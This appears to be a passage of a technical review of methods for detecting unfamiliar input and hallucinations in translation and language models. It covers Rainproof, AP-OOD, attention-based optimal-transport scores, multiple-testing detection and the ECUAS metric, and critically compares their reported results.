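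The paper gives inconsistent AUROCs for the Mahalanobis distance on language shifts. Its summary figure is 0.92, but its separate results for the six language pairs average 0.81. For MSP, energy and Rainproof, the corresponding averages match the summary figures to within 0.01. If the separate results are right, Rainproof's lead on language shifts is much larger than the summary figures suggest. In another comparison, limited to closely related languages, a data depth score like the one in TRUSTED reached 0.57, and Rainproof without references reached 0.85.

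Rainproof did worse on larger translation systems. On a Facebook model tested with Russian and German, it scored 0.72 without references and 0.74 with them, while the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.62. On BLOOMZ, a multilingual language model, only the version with references beat the Mahalanobis distance. Rainproof failed on NLLB, a translation system designed to cover as many languages as possible. NLLB users have to declare the source language, and Darrin and colleagues gave it sentences in a different one. Rainproof without references scored 0.57, while the likelihood of the output scored 0.80. They argue that these inputs weren't really OOD, because the model had learned the languages and only the label was wrong.

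### Settings and cost

Darrin and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 and a temperature of 2 for the version without references. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution, making more of the tail visible. For the version with references, values of α near 0 worked best. In both cases the tail seems to contain much of the useful information, so Rainproof would probably lose much of its accuracy with an interface that returns only the top few probabilities.

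As with the layer-wise method, these recommendations are based on results from the benchmark's own OOD texts. Darrin and colleagues reply that some settings worked consistently across shifts, while the effect of temperature on MSP and energy varied by dataset.

At α = 0.5, the Rényi divergence equals −2 · log Σ √(pᵢ qᵢ), which depends on the same sum as the Fisher-Rao distance. With references and the same temperature, the two measures would then give the same nearest example and rank all inputs in the same order. On dialogue, however, the Rényi divergence scored 0.86 and Fisher-Rao scored 0.76. That gap must come from a different α or temperature, not from a general advantage of the Rényi divergence.

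Rainproof takes about 2 milliseconds per input without references and 90 with them, compared with 0.1 for MSP and 3 for the Mahalanobis distance. Preparing the reference set takes extra time, since the model has to generate an output for every example. Using more than about 1,200 examples made little difference, but even 1,200 take a lot of storage. Each example needs one number per token in the vocabulary, which adds up to 60 million numbers for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

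### AP-OOD and the return to embeddings

Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) offer a newer method, *AP-OOD*, for designers who have access to the model's internals. They start from an existing method that averages the embeddings of all the tokens in a text and computes the Mahalanobis distance of that average. They point out that averaging can hide what is unusual about a text. Suppose every familiar text has two tokens with embeddings near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and an unfamiliar text has tokens at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both texts average to about (0, 0), so a detector that uses only the average can't separate them.

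AP-OOD learns which tokens to emphasise. It builds on the squared Mahalanobis distance, which is a sum of squared differences along a set of directions. For each direction w, AP-OOD weights a token with embedding z in proportion to exp(β · w·z), so tokens pointing along w count for more. It takes the weighted average of w·z over the text, subtracts the same weighted average over all the training tokens, and squares the difference. The sum of these squares over all directions measures how unusual the text is.

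With w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the tokens of a familiar text in the example have w·z values of 2 and −2 and weights of 0.98 and 0.02, so their weighted average is about 1.93. Both tokens of the unfamiliar text have a value of 0, so their average is 0. The squared difference from the training data is 0 for the familiar text and about 3.7 for the unfamiliar one. If β is 0, every token has the same weight, and with the right number of directions the method becomes the ordinary Mahalanobis distance again.

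During training, AP-OOD learns directions that keep the distance small on familiar texts, with a penalty that stops them from shrinking to zero. The language model itself stays unchanged. Training needs no OOD texts, but Hofmann and colleagues did use a separate set of them to choose β and the number of directions.

They tested AP-OOD on a classifier of machine sounds and three text models. The first text model was PEGASUS, a summarization model fine-tuned on BBC news, which was given other news, Reddit posts and chat dialogues. The second was an English-French translation model, which was given eight collections, including software texts, the Koran and film subtitles. The third was Pythia-160M, a decoder-only model, which has no separate encoder and continues a text, as most current chatbots do. The table gives average AUROCs. The figure in brackets is the share of OOD texts missed when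 the detector accepts 95% of familiar ones, not the FPR. Perplexity is a baseline that treats text as unusual when the model gives it low probability.

| Test | Mahalanobis | Perplexity | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization, input embeddings | 0.884 (40%) | – | 0.989 (5%) |
| Summarization, output | 0.860 (42%) | 0.638 (63%) | 0.964 (16%) |
| Translation, output | 0.715 (84%) | 0.723 (77%) | 0.774 (70%) |
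| Pythia-160M, input | 0.678 (76%) | 0.776 (59%) | 0.867 (56%) |

The largest gain was on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, which, like the training data, are news. With input embeddings, AP-OOD missed 13% of them, compared with 92% for the Mahalanobis distance. In translation, AP-OOD still missed most of the OOD texts. But three of the eight translation sets are news texts from the same WMT15 collection as the training data, so it isn't obvious that a detector should flag them.

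Hofmann and colleagues don't compare AP-OOD with Rainproof or TRUSTED, so their results don't show which is better. Their entropy baseline gives a hint about Rainproof, which ranks inputs by average entropy when it is used without references and α approaches 1. The baseline's AUROC was 0.793 on summarization and 0.691 on translation, both lower than AP-OOD's, but Rainproof might have done better with its recommended settings.

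Scores based on output probabilities do better against embedding methods in translation than in summarization. This may be because a source sentence leaves a translator few choices, so widely spread probabilities suggest that the input is unfamiliar. An article has many good summaries, so the probabilities are spread out even when the input is familiar. The same reasoning would apply to Rainproof when it is used without references, but LOFTER has no summarization test that could check this.

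AP-OOD can also detect unfamiliar input before the model has written anything. For a batch of 32 texts, it added 7 milliseconds to the 28 milliseconds the PEGASUS encoder took, while generating the summaries took 35 seconds. Rainproof needs the output probabilities, so it can only reject an input after the model has generated at least part of an answer.

The test on Pythia shows that the method works on the same type of architecture as current large language models, but Pythia is tiny by comparison, with only 160 million parameters. Even on this small model, AP-OOD missed 91% of a set of company annual reports. Hofmann and colleagues name further obstacles for large models. Developers often keep the training data secret, and the data are so broad that it's hard to find text clearly outside them. Large models are also trained in several stages on different data, which makes it unclear which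 distribution should count as familiar.

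## Whether detecting unfamiliar input reveals wrong output

Flagging unfamiliar input helps users only if the system tends to get that input wrong. Darrin and colleagues checked this for the translation models in LOFTER. They set each detector's threshold to discard about 20% of the familiar sentences, then measured the average BLEU of the remaining translations.

### Filtering translations

| Filter | BLEU, familiar texts | BLEU, OOD texts | BLEU, all texts | Share of all texts removed |
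|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7 | 30.8 | 48.1 | 0% |
| Rainproof without references, Rényi | 56.1 | 39.9 | 54.8 | 31.8% |
| Rainproof with references, Rényi | 53.9 | 31.1 | 51.0 | 32.0% |
| Likelihood of the output | 58.1 | 35.0 | 55.3 | 25.5% |
| Energy score | 56.7 | 31.9 | 52.0 | 22.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 53.7 | 31.9 | 50.3 | 33.5% |

The likelihood filter uses the average log-probability of the tokens the model wrote. It was a weaker OOD detector than Rainproof, with an AUROC of 0.78 on language shifts and 0.73 on domain shifts, yet it produced the highest overall BLEU and discarded fewer texts. The comparison isn't quite even, because Darrin and colleagues fine-tuned the translation model further for the likelihood filter.

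Even a perfect OOD detector would have done worse than the likelihood filter. The averages imply that about a quarter of the texts were OOD. Discarding exactly those would have removed about as many texts as the likelihood filter did and left only the familiar texts, which had a BLEU of 53.7. The likelihood filter reached 55.3 because it also removed familiar sentences that the model translated badly.

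How well unfamiliar input predicts poor translation depends on the kind of shift. Translations of sentences in the wrong language averaged 18.3 BLEU, against 60.5 for familiar sentences. The reference-free version of Rainproof removed 83% of the wrong-language sentences and raised overall BLEU from 50.1 to 61.6, compared with 59.7 for likelihood. Medical and parliamentary texts, however, scored 43.3 BLEU, only 3.6 points below the familiar texts in that test. A perfect OOD detector could have raised the overall average there by only 0.7 points.

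Under this domain shift, Rainproof with references removed 63% of the OOD texts, and the BLEU of the remaining ones fell by 5.9 points to 37.4. These averages imply that the discarded translations had a BLEU of about 47, as good as those of familiar texts. This may be because the score compares the model's word probabilities with those for a reference set of everyday sentences. A medical leaflet leads the model to give high probability to words for doses and side effects, which are rare in that set, so the leaflet gets a high anomaly score even if the model translates those words well. A bad translation that uses everyday words could even get a lower anomaly score than a correct one.

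MSP had a similar problem, lowering the BLEU of the OOD texts it kept by 4.1 points overall and by 9.9 under domain shift. A failing model can look confident when it repeats text, because repeated text is highly predictable. The Spanish system, for example, wrote a long string of the letter a when given the Catalan for "This is a fish".

Darrin and colleagues conclude that Rainproof's scores correlate better with translation quality than those of traditional detectors. They measured quality with BLEU, BERTScore, which compares embeddings of the words, and COMET, a model trained to predict human ratings. Without references, the Rényi score had a correlation with BLEU of −0.27 on familiar texts and −0.38 on OOD texts, so more anomalous scores tended to accompany worse translations in both groups.

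They object to likelihood because they say high likelihood goes with good translations of familiar texts but bad translations of OOD texts. That reversal appears only with BERTScore, where the correlations were 0.25 for familiar texts and −0.23 for OOD texts. Both correlations were positive with BLEU (0.28 and 0.06) and COMET (0.44 and 0.23). Over all texts, likelihood also correlated more strongly with COMET than the Rényi score did (0.44 against −0.33). The claim that the Rényi score agrees better with translation quality therefore holds up fairly well against MSP and energy, but not against likelihood.

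BLEU is a rough guide to the quality of individual sentences. "Ell m'ha dit that the seva house was haunted", which is half Catalan, scored 27.8, while the nearly correct "Austràlia is not Austria" scored 21.9. Averaging over thousands of sentences reduces this noise. Even then, the BLEU of the texts that remain after filtering doesn't reflect the good translations that users lose, so a filter that kept only the easiest sentences would score very well.

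### When the training data cover almost everything

Darrin and colleagues chose translation models for a single language pair because it's clear which languages are unfamiliar to such models. They also asked BLOOMZ, a multilingual model that can follow instructions, to translate sentences into English. They treated German as the OOD language because BLOOMZ's developers had not specifically trained it on German.

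Rainproof without references had an AUROC of 0.58, little better than chance. With references it reached 0.71, compared with 0.66 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.59 for MSP. Even the best of these had an FPR of 0.80, so catching 95% of the German sentences would mean rejecting four out of five familiar ones. The BLOOMZ results don't include BLEU, so they don't show whether the undetected German sentences were translated badly.

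A model "not specifically trained on German" may still have seen some German. A large multilingual training collection may contain German quotations, names and stray web pages, and German shares many words with languages the model did learn. Familiarity is therefore a matter of degree, and a designer has no obvious threshold for calling an input unfamiliar.

A broad model can also fail on input that looks ordinary. A question about the birthplace of a little-known poet, for example, resembles thousands of others in the training data, but the answer may not be there. No detector that examines only the wording of the question could recognise this, so it makes more sense to look for signs of error in how the model produces its answer.

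### Unusual attention to the source

Piantanida, Colombo and colleagues took this approach to translation in *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues, 2022), presented at the ACL conference in 2023. They define a hallucination as a translation whose content is detached from the source sentence, and they look for unusual patterns in cross-attention, the mechanism that links the translation to the source. Each time the model writes a token, cross-attention gives every source token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Averaging these weights over the translation shows how much attention each source token received. In hallucinations, most of the attention often goes to a few irrelevant tokens, such as punctuation.

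Guerreiro and colleagues propose three scores that measure how unusual the pattern is. They use optimal transport, which calculates the smallest change needed to turn one distribution into another.

Wass-to-Unif compares the attention π with an even spread over the n source tokens. It treats every move between tokens as equally costly, so the distance is

½ · Σ |πᵢ − 1/n|

With four source tokens, evenly spread attention scores 0, and attention fixed entirely on the final full stop scores 0.75.

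Wass-to-Data compares a translation's attention with that of good translations, drawn from the 250,000 with the highest COMET scores in a held-out collection. For each new translation, it measures the distance to up to 1,000 of these that are similar in length, then averages the four smallest distances. Here the distance also depends on how far the attention has to move, so moving 0.3 of it by two positions adds 0.6.

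Wass-Combo uses Wass-to-Unif if that score is higher than for 99.9% of good translations, and Wass-to-Data otherwise.

The test data were 3,415 German-English news translations in which human annotators had marked hallucinations. The model had produced these errors without any tampering with its input or training data. Fully detached hallucinations have no relation to the source, strongly detached ones have little, and oscillatory ones wrongly repeat words or phrases. The table gives AUROCs, with the FPR in brackets. This FPR is for catching 90% of hallucinations, not the usual 95%.

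| Score | All hallucinations | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Oscillatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wass-to-Unif | 0.80 (72%) | 0.96 (3%) | 0.72 (88%) | 0.70 (79%) |
| Wass-to-Data | 0.84 (48%) | 0.88 (37%) | 0.78 (64%) | 0.88 (40%) |
| Wass-Combo | 0.87 (48%) | 0.97 (4%) | 0.79 (65%) | 0.86 (41%) |
| Likelihood of the output | 0.83 (59%) | 0.96 (5%) | 0.80 (65%) | 0.71 (73%) |
| LaBSE (separate model) | 0.92 (27%) | 0.99 (1%) | 0.90 (29%) | 0.85 (50%) |

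Most of Wass-Combo's improvement over likelihood came from detecting oscillatory hallucinations. Likelihood also detected fully detached hallucinations easily, and it did about as well as Wass-Combo on strongly detached ones. Most of the oscillatory cases that Wass-Combo missed were mild. LaBSE, which compares the meaning of the source and the translation, did better overall, but it's a separate model trained on billions of sentences, while Wass-Combo uses information that the translator already computes.

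Like an OOD detector, this method compares each new case with a reference set and flags the outliers. Rainproof's reference set contains familiar inputs, however well the model translated them, whereas Guerreiro and colleagues keep only cases that the model translated well. A low score therefore means that the model is behaving much as it does on successful translations.

The three scores need a model with cross-attention between an encoder that reads the source and a separate decoder that writes the translation. In a decoder-only model, the same attention covers the instructions, the source and the words already written, so there is no distribution over the source alone. When a model answers a question from memory, there is no source text for the answer to be detached from. Guerreiro and colleagues tested only fairly small translation models and leave larger ones to future work.

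### Treating correct answers as normal

For language models that answer questions, "hallucination" usually means a factual error. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, adapt a procedure that Magesh, Veeravalli and others had developed for OOD detection. The adapted procedure tests whether a question behaves like those the model answers correctly, rather than whether an input fits the training distribution.

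The method samples 20 answers to each question and computes four scores of how much they disagree. One is semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning and measures how widely the model's probability is spread over the groups. For each score, the method then compares the question with a calibration set of correctly answered questions:

p = (1 + number of calibration questions with a score at least as high) / (1 + size of the calibration set)

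A small p means that few correctly answered questions show so much disagreement. To combine the four p-values, the method sorts them from smallest to largest and flags the question if any is below its own limit. The limits rise along the list, so two moderately suspicious scores can be enough to flag a question when one alone would not. For a false alarm rate of 10%, and leaving out a small safety margin, the limits are about 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048. If the p-values are 0.020, 0.023, 0.30 and 0.60, the smallest is above its limit, but the method still flags the question because 0.023 is below 0.024.

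The earlier work on OOD detection proved that, with high probability, the false alarm rate stays within the chosen level if the calibration set is large enough. Li and colleagues rely on that theorem, but their usual calibration set of 1,000 questions was too small for a strong guarantee, and they adjusted the limits empirically. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the combined method's AUROC was between 0.94 and 0.97 for four language models. This was at most 0.01 better than the best single score for each model, and slightly worse for one. Combining scores mainly protects against choosing a bad one. At a 10% false alarm rate on Llama-2, a score based on word overlap between answers detected only 30% of hallucinations, while the combined method detected 86%.

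The labels are a weak point. Li and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it shared enough words with a reference answer, and a question as safe if at least 18 of its 20 answers were correct. They acknowledge that matching words can misjudge a rephrased answer. The scores also miss errors when a model gives the same wrong answer all 20 times, because they rely on disagreement between answers.

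In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) studied such persistent errors by asking two language models factual questions in up to 30 paraphrases and with different settings. Allowing the models to answer "I don't know" turned most of the persistent errors into expressions of uncertainty. Seven uncertainty-based detectors missed about half of the remaining errors, although results varied a lot between detectors. The detectors gave their highest average scores to answers that explicitly expressed uncertainty. Detectors that used internal states did better on persistent errors than those that relied on the model's stated confidence, which supports looking inside the model as Guerreiro and colleagues did.

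### Whether detection needs labelled errors

OOD detectors and the attention scores both learn from normal examples alone. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in a simplified setting, such examples are usually not enough to detect hallucinations. Let K be the set of all true statements and G the set of statements that a model can produce. The detector is given a list of candidates for K, sees the true statements one at a time, and can check whether any given statement is in G. It must eventually settle permanently on the right answer to whether G contains anything outside K.

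Suppose, for example, that the statements are whole numbers. The true set is either all of them or only the numbers from 1 to some unknown limit, and the model can produce every number. The detector receives 1, 2, 3 and so on. If this continues, it must eventually answer that the model doesn't hallucinate, since the true set might contain every number. But if the sequence then starts repeating old numbers, the true set may be finite, and the detector must reverse its answer. An adversary who keeps alternating between new and repeated numbers can prevent the detector from ever settling on an answer.

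Karbasi and colleagues show that hallucinations can be detected exactly when a learner could identify K, the set of true statements, from true examples alone. Most collections of candidate sets don't allow this. Their illustration, where each candidate set contains the multiples of one number, is an easy exception, because the greatest common divisor of the examples eventually identifies the right set. Detection is simple if the detector also gets examples labelled false, because it can check whether the model can produce any of them. If the model hallucinates, one of its false statements eventually appears among those examples.

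These assumptions don't match the detectors described above. The theorem concerns a single verdict on everything a model can produce, without prompts, whereas Wass-Combo scores one translation at a time. The theoretical detector has no access to probabilities or attention. It must also stop making mistakes entirely, while a practical detector can be useful with an AUROC of 0.87. The result therefore shows that true examples alone can leave the boundary between true and false undetermined, but not that detectors trained only on good examples must fail.

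OOD detectors often use information about errors indirectly. Guerreiro and colleagues select their references with COMET, which was trained on human ratings of translation quality. Li and colleagues need reference answers to decide which questions belong in the calibration set. Detectors trained directly on labelled errors can face an OOD problem themselves. Alansari and Luqman (2025) warn in *Large Language Models Hallucination* that such detectors may not generalise to new kinds of hallucination or to tasks outside their training domain.

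### Scoring answers and uncertainty together

The usual measures make it hard to tell which system serves users best. The AUROC of an error detector measures how well it separates a system's wrong answers from its right ones, but not how many answers are wrong. *ECUAS$_n$* (Estienne, Ernst and colleagues, 2026), which Piantanida co-wrote, proposes a measure that combines both. It is based on the user's choice to accept or reject each answer. Accepting a correct answer carries no penalty, accepting a wrong one carries a penalty of 1, and rejecting an answer carries a penalty of γ. If the system states a probability u that its answer is wrong, the user should accept the answer when u is at most γ.

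Since γ differs between users, ECUAS averages the cost over all possible values of γ, and a parameter n sets the weight of each value. If n is 1 and the number of possible answers is very large, the cost is u² for a correct answer and 1 + (1 − u)² for a wrong one. The average is then the error rate plus the Brier score, a standard measure of how far stated probabilities are from what happened. If n is 0, the cost is u for a correct answer and u − log u for a wrong one. For a wrong answer with u = 0.01, the cost is about 1.98 with n = 1 and 4.62 with n = 0. Estienne and colleagues recommend n = 0 where confident errors would be dangerous. As n grows, the measure approaches the error rate.

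They tested four language models on 455 TriviaQA questions and checked the answers by hand, because automatic labels were often wrong and changed the ranking of systems. This is also a reason for caution about the results of Li and colleagues, who used automatic labels on the same dataset. Ministral 3 8B had an AUROC of 0.895 when it judged whether its own answers were true, while Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.855 with the probability of the answer as its confidence. But Ministral was wrong on 23.7% of the questions and Gemini on 6.4%. On ECUAS with n = 0, where lower is better, Gemini scored 0.213 and Ministral 0.430.

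Unlike measures based on ranking, ECUAS also penalises misleading probabilities. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Estienne and colleagues compared the probability of the answer with the numerical confidence the model stated when asked. The area under the risk-coverage curve, a common ranking measure, was almost the same for both, at 0.025 and 0.024. But ECUAS with n = 0 was 0.272 for the answer's probability and 0.462 for the stated confidence.

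Their analysis also shows why the probability of one exact wording is a poor measure of confidence. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5 and "It's Paris" 0.4, its confidence that the answer is Paris should be 0.9. This supports methods such as semantic entropy.

Estienne and colleagues don't apply ECUAS to OOD detectors. A designer would first have to convert Rainproof's divergences and the attention distances into probabilities of error, using a set of outputs labelled right or wrong. ECUAS also requires a penalty for each error, which is harder to define for translation, where an output can be partly right. Estienne and colleagues accept that ECUAS may not be the right measure if users only need a ranking and will choose the threshold by trial.
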